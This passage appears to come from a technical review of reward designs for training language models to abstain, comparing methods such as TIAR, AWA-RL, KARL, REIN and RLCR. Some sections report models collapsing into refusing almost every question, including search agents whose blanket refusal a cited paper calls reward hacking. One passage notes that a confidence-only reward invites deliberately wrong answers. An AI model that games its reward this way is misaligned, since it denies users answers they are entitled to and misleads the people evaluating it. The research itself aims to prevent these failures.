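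Jha and colleagues' explanation is that the informed model couldn't recover from saying "I don't know" about 60% of the time after supervised training, against about 30% for the random one. The results only partly support this. On the medical questions, the informed model ended up abstaining on at most 8%, so it had not got stuck refusing. On MATH, a strongly negative reward for abstaining brought it back to answering 95% of the problems, but its accuracy did not recover. The experiments don't show that the share of "I don't know" labels caused this lasting damage to its maths. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting that share to 20–30%, but did not test this.

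The supervised training itself may have caused the damage, as it did to Llama's maths in *TruthRL* even though the training data contained no refusals. But when Liang and colleagues warm-started a model by training it on worked reasoning written by a larger model, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 55.4%.

### What to measure before training

A developer can check for most of these problems before reinforcement learning by sampling eight responses from the model to each of a few hundred training questions. The share of questions with at least one abstention shows whether the model abstains often enough for training to reinforce abstention. If almost no questions have one, changing the prompt or listing "I don't know" as an option takes less work than a warm start and is less likely to damage the model.

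The same responses can be used to test the grader. Suppose it accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and a careful check of a sample of the rejected ones finds that 30% are right. Then about 180 of the 600 rejected answers are right, so the grader's false-negative rate is 180/580, or 31%, and the model's accuracy is 58% rather than the measured 40%. Under (1, 0, −1), training would push this model to refuse even though answering is the better choice on average. Fixing the grader should then come before adjusting the reward. Yue and Vance also recommend counting rejections by kind of question, because the overall rate would not have revealed the problem with former states.

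The accuracy to compare with the break-even point is the accuracy measured by the grader, because the grader's scores determine the reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this kind of comparison in seven settings, covering logic problems, code and abstention on maths. No run that started above the break-even point collapsed.

Runs that started slightly below the break-even point sometimes survived, because the model improved before it stopped answering. On the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov compared these runs with a control that gave rewards at random at the model's initial success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs that started below that point, all the control runs collapsed, while five of the runs with a real checker survived and two were undecided.

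This suggests starting with an easy reward and making it stricter once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on the harder logic problems. In all three runs, models trained first with the easier reward still made real attempts on at least 67% of the relevant problems after the switch. Models trained with the stricter reward from the start fell to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47%. With a ternary reward, this approach would mean starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it later, but they did not test this with abstention.

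## Does it help to set the abstention value separately for each question?

A fixed abstention value gives "I don't know" the same reward on a question the model nearly always gets right as on one it has no chance of answering. Several methods make the value depend on the question, so that abstaining earns a high reward on hard questions and a low one on easy ones. Pan and colleagues justify this by arguing that the ternary reward treats all questions as equally difficult.

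A fixed abstention value already separates easy questions from hard ones, which weakens the argument for setting it separately for each question. Someone who minds a wrong answer as much as they value a right one wants the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the question. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer set that threshold.

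Varying the abstention value by question could still help during training. It could strengthen the training signal in the right direction, compensate for noise in small groups, or keep the model from drifting into refusal early on. It could also only change the confidence threshold for answering, in which case a comparison with fixed (1, 0, −1) rewards would mix the effect of a different threshold with the effect of varying the value.

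### Labels made before training

The simplest version is the "knowledge-enhanced" variant in *TruthRL*. It uses the labels described earlier, which mark a question as unknown if the untrained model got it wrong in all 256 samples. On unknown questions, abstaining earns +1 and any other response earns −1. The other questions keep their usual binary or ternary reward. The results below are for Llama with documents, averaged over the four benchmarks.

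| Reward | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstention rate | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Binary with labels | 50.0 | 38.3 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Ternary | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Ternary with labels | 42.1 | 18.9 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

The labels helped the binary reward, which otherwise never rewards abstaining. About four in five of the new abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The labels made the results slightly worse with the ternary reward. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the labels being fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

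GRPO's normalisation supports their explanation. When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, the advantages are the same whether abstaining earns 0 or 1, so the labels can't strengthen the push to abstain on questions the model never gets right. On an unknown question, they change the ternary reward's effect only if the model gets the question right after all. The variant then gives that right answer −1, the same as a wrong one, which can penalise an answer the model has just learned. The loss was only 2.4 points, though, so some of it may be chance.

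### A stronger push at the same threshold

TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, estimates a question's difficulty from p̂, the share of correct answers among the responses in the group that attempt one, so the estimate changes as the model does. By abstaining, the model avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂, so Pan and colleagues value an abstention at 1 − 2p̂. This is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

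Setting the abstention reward to 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, leaves the threshold for answering at one half. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds 1 − 2p only when p > 0.5. The gap between the two rewards is twice as large as with a fixed abstention reward of 0, so the incentive is stronger but favors the same choice.

Pan and colleagues first used 1 − 2p̂ as the reward for abstaining, which caused the coupling problem described earlier. In a group with one correct answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, p̂ is 0.2, so an abstention receives a reward of 0.6 and the correct answer loses about a third of its advantage. TIAR therefore adds 1 − 2p̂ to the abstentions' advantages after normalisation, which leaves the other advantages unchanged.

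| Outcome | Advantage, fixed value of 0 | Advantage, 1 − 2p̂ as the reward | Advantage, TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1.98 | 1.34 | 1.98 |
| Abstention (3) | 0.54 | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Wrong (4) | −0.90 | −0.99 | −0.90 |

Adding the term after normalisation has another advantage, which Pan and colleagues don't mention. Normalisation would otherwise cancel the term in groups with only abstentions and wrong answers, where the model most needs to learn to abstain.

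There is little evidence that TIAR works better than a fixed value. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 CRAG questions for 20 steps, about two passes through the data, with one random seed. They tested the models on the 31 datasets of AbstentionBench, using an F1 score that combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 score than the fixed ternary reward on 17 of the 31 datasets. If TIAR had no effect, it would still do better on at least 17 about 36% of the time. TIAR had higher accuracy on 11 of 24 datasets.

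Changing the strength of the added term gave erratic results. Llama's accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, was 54% with no added term, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small term destabilises training. It seems likelier that two runs of the same method can differ this much, which would hide the effect they were trying to measure. The test also matches the training poorly, because every training question had an answer and AbstentionBench centres on questions that have none.

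### Why a reward of 0.05 can be too much

*To Answer or to Abstain* studies search agents that can query Wikipedia up to 20 times before answering a question that combines several facts. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention r, so the answering threshold is r. The agents were versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Some went straight to reinforcement learning, and others first had supervised training on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table shows the results with a fixed r, as percentages averaged over three benchmarks.

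| r | From scratch: correct | From scratch: abstained | After supervised training: correct | After supervised training: abstained | After supervised training: conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 46.9 | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| 0.6 | – | – | 43.8 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
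| 0.8 | – | – | 42.6 | 44.1 | 74.7 |

At r = 0.05, an agent should answer any question it has more than a 5% chance of getting right, but the agent trained from scratch refused every question. The paper calls this reward hacking and points out that refusing is much easier than searching.

Such a small abstention reward r was probably enough because the paper normalises rewards within each group of 16 responses, though it doesn't test this explanation. In groups without a correct answer, normalisation cancels the size of r, so raising r from 0 to 0.05 produces the full push towards abstaining.

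After that, the effective threshold rises to one half as answers become rare, for the reasons given earlier. The agent trained from scratch with r = 0 reached only 50% conditional accuracy by the end of training, so it was probably below one half at the start. The agent with supervised training got 53% of the test questions right before reinforcement learning, and it never collapsed. However, the paper dropped training questions that the model got wrong in every trial attempt, which weakens the inference because it should have made groups without a correct answer less common.

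### A value based on past success

The paper's own method, AWA-RL, replaces the fixed r with 1 − p^γ. Here p is how often a model already trained with a binary reward answers that question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. The "courage" setting γ is between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.8, abstaining earns 0.2 at γ = 1 and 0.04 at γ = 0.2.

Answering is better than abstaining when p > 1 − p^γ, so each γ sets a threshold for p. The threshold is 0.5 at γ = 1, about 0.38 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.25 at γ = 0.2. A fixed r of 0.25 would have about the same threshold as γ = 0.2, but the per-question value makes a difference when a group's success rate falls well below p by chance. For example, an easy question with p = 0.8 might get one correct and four wrong answers in a group, a success rate of 20%. A fixed r of 0.25 would reinforce the abstentions in that group, while the per-question value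 at γ = 0.2, about 0.04, would not.

AWA-RL then corrects the value during training by comparing the share of responses in the batch that abstain with the expected share, which is the average of 1 − p^γ. The value falls for every question when the agent abstains more than expected, reaching −1 if the agent refuses everything, and rises towards 1 when the agent abstains less than expected. For example, if the expected share is 20% and a question's starting value is 0.24, that question's value reaches zero when the agent abstains on about 35% of the batch and is negative beyond that, ignoring some smoothing and rounding.

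A negative value makes an abstention worse than a wrong answer. Normalisation preserves that order, so the correction still works in groups without a correct answer. This is probably why AWA-RL didn't collapse when trained from scratch. At γ = 0.2 the agent abstained on 24.6% of questions, and no setting of γ led to more than 40%. γ therefore acts partly as a target for the refusal rate, so the thresholds above describe only the starting values. The main results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the correction and how much from the per-question values.

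After supervised training, moving from r = 0 to AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 raised conditional accuracy from 55.9% to 66.2% and lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9%. The agent abstained on 18 more questions per 100, and only about 13% of the answers it gave up were right. A fixed r of 0.2 did worse on both measures, with 48.8% accuracy and 64.9% conditional accuracy.

The advantage disappears at higher refusal rates. At γ = 1, the agent got 45.8% right and 15.9% wrong, for a truthfulness score of 29.9. With a fixed r of 0.6, it got 43.8% right and 14.1% wrong, for a score of 29.7. AWA-RL is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to remove the worst guesses and keep nearly all the correct answers, or who has to train from scratch. It also takes more compute, because it needs an earlier training run and a sampling pass over the training questions to estimate p.

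### Asking whether any response in the group was right

*KARL* uses the eight responses sampled for each question to estimate whether the model can answer it. If at least one is correct, the rewards for correct, abstaining and wrong responses are (1, −1, −1), the same as a binary reward. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. Unlike TruthRL's labels, this estimate changes as the model changes during training.

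After normalisation, groups without a correct answer have the same advantages under KARL's reward as under the ternary reward (1, 0, −1). In groups with a correct answer, abstentions score as low as wrong answers, so KARL's reward starts to discourage abstaining at a lower chance of being right than the ternary reward does. If seven of the eight responses are answers, training on average encourages the abstention when the model has less than about a 22% chance of being right, and discourages it above that. This threshold is 25% with four answers and 50% with one.

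KARL's reward alone barely changed the results. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, answering from memory.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 |
| KARL's reward alone | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 |
| Half binary, half KARL's reward | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 | 19.2 |
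| Half-and-half, then KARL's reward alone | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 |

The last row is the full method, which begins with a stage where half the questions have a binary reward. That reward doesn't push the model to abstain when every answer in a group is wrong, so the model has time to become more accurate before the pressure to abstain dominates. If all the questions in that stage have the binary reward, the model stops abstaining and the later stage can't reverse this.

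Compared with the ternary reward, the full method gave Llama a higher truthfulness score on all four test sets. The largest gain was on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, from 35.0 to 48.2. Qwen2.5 7B's score rose on three test sets, but on Natural Questions it fell from 6.8 to 2.1, because the model gave 14.4 more correct answers per 100 questions and 19.1 more wrong ones.

*KARL* reports a different score, called Rely, on which the full method beats the ternary reward in that comparison, 51.3 to 26.0. Rely equals accuracy plus U(1 − U), where U is the abstention rate. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises this score only while the model abstains on less than half of the questions. The ternary Qwen abstained on 83% of Natural Questions, so abstentions beyond 50% would have lowered its Rely score even when they replaced wrong answers.

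The KARL experiments lack a comparison with a fixed abstention value below 0, which would also lower the threshold for answering and produce more answers. Without that test, it is hard to credit the gain to KARL's estimate of what the model knows. The estimate also depends on the training questions. When the researchers trained on questions that the untrained model got right about 90% of the time, nearly every group contained a correct answer. The trained model then abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong.

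*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test with groups of 16 and adds a self-assessment step. The model writes its reasoning, then a short reflection on whether its draft answer is reliable, then a final answer or "I don't know". A separate reward depends on whether the reflection matches the draft's correctness.

Apart from the rewards for reflection and formatting, REIN gives 12 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An abstention gets 4 if none of the 16 responses to the question is correct and −4 otherwise, so it scores below a wrong answer on any question that the model solved even once. If 15 of the 16 responses are answers, training on average encourages the abstention when the success rate is below roughly 9% and discourages it when the rate is higher.

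The results fit such a low threshold. On GSM8K, adding the abstention reward to ordinary training raised Qwen2.5 7B's conditional accuracy from 84.8% to 90.2% and lowered its coverage from 99.8% to 93.5%. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.3%, so about 5% of the answers it gave up would have been right. Adding the reflection reward as well raised conditional accuracy by just 0.4 points, but it cut the share of wrong drafts that the model endorsed on reflection from 20% to 11%.

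Huang and colleagues also checked the abstentions against 64 samples per question. For 83% of the abstentions on GSM8K and 78% on MATH, none of the samples was correct. That would be strong evidence of selective abstention if the samples came from a model that answers everything. If they came from the trained model, a question it always refuses would have no correct samples by definition.

In the REIN paper's comparison, REIN got 85.0% of GSM8K right at 93.8% coverage, against 80.6% at 92.7% for TruthRL. Little of this gap can come from the abstention value, because REIN already got 84.6% right without its abstention and reflection rewards, so the TruthRL model was worse at these maths problems. A fixed ternary reward in REIN's training setup would have been a fairer baseline.

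### Paying for abstention only on unanswerable questions

Abstain-R1, by Liang and colleagues, sets the abstention value according to whether the training data marks a question as answerable. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Abstaining therefore earns less than a wrong answer, which puts its value outside the range that defines a ternary reward. If a model can identify a question as answerable, guessing earns more than abstaining, however small its chance of being right. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing, and any other response earns 0.

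The model doesn't see these labels, so it has to estimate the probability u that a question is unanswerable. Let p be the chance of a correct answer if the question is answerable. Answering then earns (1 − u)p on average, and abstaining with a correct explanation earns u − (1 − u). Abstaining is better when u > (1 + p)/(2 + p), a threshold between 50% and 67% depending on p. If the model can't explain what is missing, the threshold is between 77% and 87%.

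Liang and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining on answerable questions. The table gives percentages of the answerable or unanswerable questions in their test.

| Reward for abstaining on answerable questions | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Answerable: conditional accuracy | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 72 | 82.4 |
| −0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 74 | 63.9 |
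| −1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 72 | 68.1 |

With a reward of 0, the model refused 15.8 more answerable questions per 100 than with −1 and gave 11.1 fewer correct answers. About 70% of the extra refusals therefore replaced correct answers, which is what random refusals would produce. The model became more willing to refuse in general, but no better at telling which answerable questions it would get wrong. The −1 penalty therefore mainly limits the side effects of training on unanswerable questions.

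The effect of unanswerable questions also depends heavily on the starting model. *To Answer or to Abstain* included them when training its search agents with a binary reward. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the ordinary test questions, and the one with supervised training abstained on 1.8%.

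## Is it better to train a stated confidence and decide on abstention afterwards?

A ternary reward fixes the answering threshold during training, so a developer who wants a different threshold has to train the model again. In the main alternative, the model answers every question and states its probability of being right, and the training reward depends on both. Whoever deploys the model then sets a threshold, perhaps 50% for a quiz app and 95% for drug doses, and a program withholds every answer whose stated probability falls below it.

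### Rewarding an honest number

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCR, a version of this design that is often used as a comparison. RLCR gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model is right 70% of the time, its Brier score averages 0.21 when it reports 70% confidence and 0.25 when it reports 90%, so it gets a higher average reward for reporting honestly.

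The reward must include a term for correct answers, because the Brier score alone can favor deliberately wrong ones. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. Honestly reporting 30% confidence would give it an average penalty of 0.21, but it could avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Che and colleagues show that rewarding the Brier score alone would push accuracy down on every question the model gets right less than half the time.

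RLCR weights correctness and confidence equally, so a model that reports its true chance p of being right earns an average reward of p². This rises with p, so the best behaviour, as Damani and colleagues prove, is to give the likeliest answer and report its chance honestly. Che and colleagues argue that the correctness term must strictly outweigh the confidence term, because p² is almost flat near zero. Improving from a 2% to a 4% chance of being right raises the average reward by only 0.001 with equal weights, but by 0.021 if the reward for correctness is 2. The best behaviour is the same in both cases, but with equal weights training barely pushes the model to improve on its hardest questions.

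Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with RLCR and with a binary reward, using GRPO without group normalisation or a KL anchor. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, binary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
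| HotpotQA → six other benchmarks | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths → maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths → five other benchmarks | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The stated confidence became much more accurate, with almost no loss of correct answers. But low calibration error isn't enough for deciding when to abstain. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% on every question is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports give no basis for choosing which answers to withhold. Useful abstention requires right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones. With RLCR, they did so in 69% of pairs on HotpotQA and 67% on maths, where chance is 50%. A separate classifier, trained to judge the binary model's answers, reached 78% on maths.

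### A design with no gate to close

Che and colleagues recommend the confidence design as a cure for collapse, because a model that always answers has no gate that can close.

In simulations with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers, the ideal policy answered 3.5%, 25.9% or 46.9% of questions, depending on how well the model could tell easy questions from hard ones. The confidence design answered 3.4%, 24.6% and 44.2%, while the ternary design answered none in all three cases. With a penalty of 1, where answering everything gained reward on average, both designs matched the ideal, so the confidence design's advantage applies to conditions that cause the ternary design to collapse into always abstaining.

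The protection depends on scoring every report. A developer who cares only about answers above the threshold might give all reports below it the same score. When Che and colleagues simulated this, the learned confidence fell to just below the threshold (0.7499 for a threshold of 0.75) and stopped, because lowering it further no longer changed the score.

They also trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on the mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy questions on which the same model had refused almost everything under a ternary reward. The reward for a correct answer was 2. In three runs, the model's coverage of easy questions at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, while accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with Qwen2.5 7B ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

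Coverage of about 80% is far better than near-total refusal, but the model still withholds about a fifth of the answers worth giving. A shorter run of the 1.5B model with a different optimiser reached only 60%. A mixture with these proportions starts at about 39% accuracy, close to the reported 43%, so the later accuracy figures suggest the model learned answers to many of the hard questions. If it memorised them during 8,000 steps of training, the gains would not carry over to new questions.

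The biggest caveat is that the model did not state its confidence. A linear probe, a small trained layer, calculated a confidence score from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer, so the score can't reflect how the reasoning went. Che and colleagues say that stated confidence is untested in their setting, and cite evidence that it follows a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. This reward may also be unnecessary for training a probe, since the classifier that Yue and Vance fitted to an untrained model chose when to answer about as well as reinforcement learning did.

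### One reward for every threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) developed a design between training abstention directly and training a stated confidence. They began with a ternary reward that depended on the user's risk level t, a number between 0 and 1 stated in the prompt. The model was supposed to answer only if its chance of being right was above t. The penalty for a wrong answer was t/(1 − t), and t varied randomly from question to question.

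The model, Qwen3 4B, refused at about the same rate whatever t was, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random risk levels add to training. They used GRPO for this experiment, and its group normalisation may also have contributed because it often cancels out the size of the penalty.

They then removed t from the prompt and asked the model to state a confidence c. They rescaled the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which makes t the threshold for answering. For each t, the response counts as an answer if c is at least t and as an abstention otherwise, and the final reward is the average over all values of t.

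For example, suppose the model states 80% confidence. It answers at thresholds up to 0.8 and abstains at the rest, where its reward averages 0.8. A correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1, so the average reward over all thresholds is 0.96 if the answer is correct and −0.64 if it is wrong. RLCR gives the same rewards, 1 − 0.2² and −0.8², and the two formulas agree for every stated confidence c. The confidence reward is therefore a ternary reward averaged over every threshold a user might choose.

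Wei and colleagues describe confidence training as complementary to *TruthRL* because confidence training governs how confidently a model answers, while *TruthRL* governs whether it answers. The two overlap more than this suggests, since applying a threshold to a stated confidence also decides whether the model answers. Still, a model could abstain when its confidence is below 50% and state its confidence in the answers it does give.

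Wu and colleagues trained their model on maths problems with the averaged reward and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Their main measure is how much the log ratio of right to wrong answers rises when the model can withhold answers at every threshold instead of answering everything. The last column gives the truthfulness score at a 50% threshold, derived from their published figures.

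| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Gain from withholding answers | Truthfulness score at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.08 | −37.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, binary reward | 36.1% | 0.10 | −25.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.80 | 17.7 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.52 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.21 | 39.8 |

Before training with the confidence reward, the small model would have done better to abstain on every question. The training made it useful without lowering its accuracy. The paper emphasises that the small model's gain from withholding answers is about four times GPT-5's. That gain doesn't measure how good the answers are, and GPT-5, from 2025, still had more than twice the small model's truthfulness score.

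Transfer to another subject was weaker. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the same model was right only 5.8% of the time when it answered everything. At a threshold of 50%, its truthfulness score rose from −79.6 before training to −40.2 after, but never answering would have scored 0. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill, and the improvement partly supports that, but a user who relied on the model's stated confidence here would get mostly wrong answers.

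They also tested a method that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. PPO, the algorithm they used for most runs, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. When they used the critic's prediction as the confidence, calibration error was lower than with the stated confidence on BeyondAIME (0.06 against 0.18) but higher on SimpleQA (0.67 against 0.46).

A model can also state its confidence in a single step of a long answer, whereas an abstention covers the whole response. In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step of a solution, and the reward used the lowest one. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct. After training, the model gave a correct step higher confidence than an incorrect one 79% of the time, up from 62% before.

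None of these experiments includes a model trained with a fixed ternary reward, so they can't show which design is better.

### A direct comparison on MATH

Mohamadi and colleagues made that comparison. They trained Qwen3.5 4B with an RLCR-style reward on the same MATH problems as their ternary models, then withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the threshold for each penalty. For each penalty, the table compares this one model with the ternary model trained for that penalty. The last column gives the ternary model's lead in points per 100 problems, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −λ.

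| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct: confidence | Correct: ternary | Wrong: confidence | Wrong: ternary | Abstained: confidence | Abstained: ternary | Ternary lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7 | 88.5 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3 | 87.6 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9 | 85.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 13.2 | 8.2 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9 | 81.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 13.0 | +4.0 |
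| 10 | 91% | 42.7 | 62.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 54.7 | 34.4 | +18.6 |

The two designs perform equally well when wrong answers carry no penalty, and the ternary reward does better at every other penalty. In theory they should tie at every penalty, because a perfectly calibrated confidence with the right threshold makes the same decisions as an ideal ternary model. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute the gap to the confidence model's harder task. It has to learn an accurate number for every question, and small errors near the threshold hurt its performance, while the ternary model only has to learn whether to answer.

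The results at penalties of 2 and 5, where the cut-offs are 67% and 83%, are almost identical, so the model hardly ever stated a confidence between those values. It placed 41% of its answers between 83% and 91%, and about 92% of those were right. That made them just worth giving at a penalty of 10, but the cut-off of 91% withheld them all. Lowering the cut-off to keep them would have raised the confidence model's score from about 17 to 23 and closed a third of the gap. Anyone who deploys such a model should therefore choose the cut-off using questions with known answers, not take it from the formula.

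The main advantage of the confidence model is that one model can serve every user, but here it scores lower than a ternary model trained with a penalty of 1. When the penalties are 2, 5 and 10, the ternary model scores about 75, 56 and 25. The confidence model scores about 69, 52 and 17, even though its threshold moves with the penalty.

The smaller leads are uncertain because each model was trained only once. Mohamadi and colleagues also chose each ternary model's checkpoint by its reward on the same 2,538 problems used for the comparison, which favours the models tuned to each penalty. That advantage is unlikely to explain a lead of 18.6 points.

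### Why the two comparisons point in opposite directions

The experiments that favour each design differ in almost everything else.

| | Comparison favouring stated confidence | Comparison favouring the ternary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short factual questions | Competition maths |
| Model | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Estimator | RLOO | Dr. GRPO |
| Training questions | 80% hard and 20% easy, so answering everything loses reward | About 88% solvable, so answering everything gains reward at penalties up to 5 |
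| When the ternary model decides | At its first token | After reasoning |
| Source of the confidence | A probe that reads the prompt | A number that the model writes |

The choice of estimator probably matters least, because neither estimator uses group normalisation. The training mixture probably matters most. Che and colleagues chose a mixture that makes collapse likely, and their ternary model had to decide whether to abstain before it could reason. On MATH, the ternary models started with high accuracy and could work through a problem before abstaining, so they faced little risk of collapse at most penalties. The confidence model on MATH had the harder task of writing a precise number, which the models of Che and colleagues did not have to do because a probe was used.
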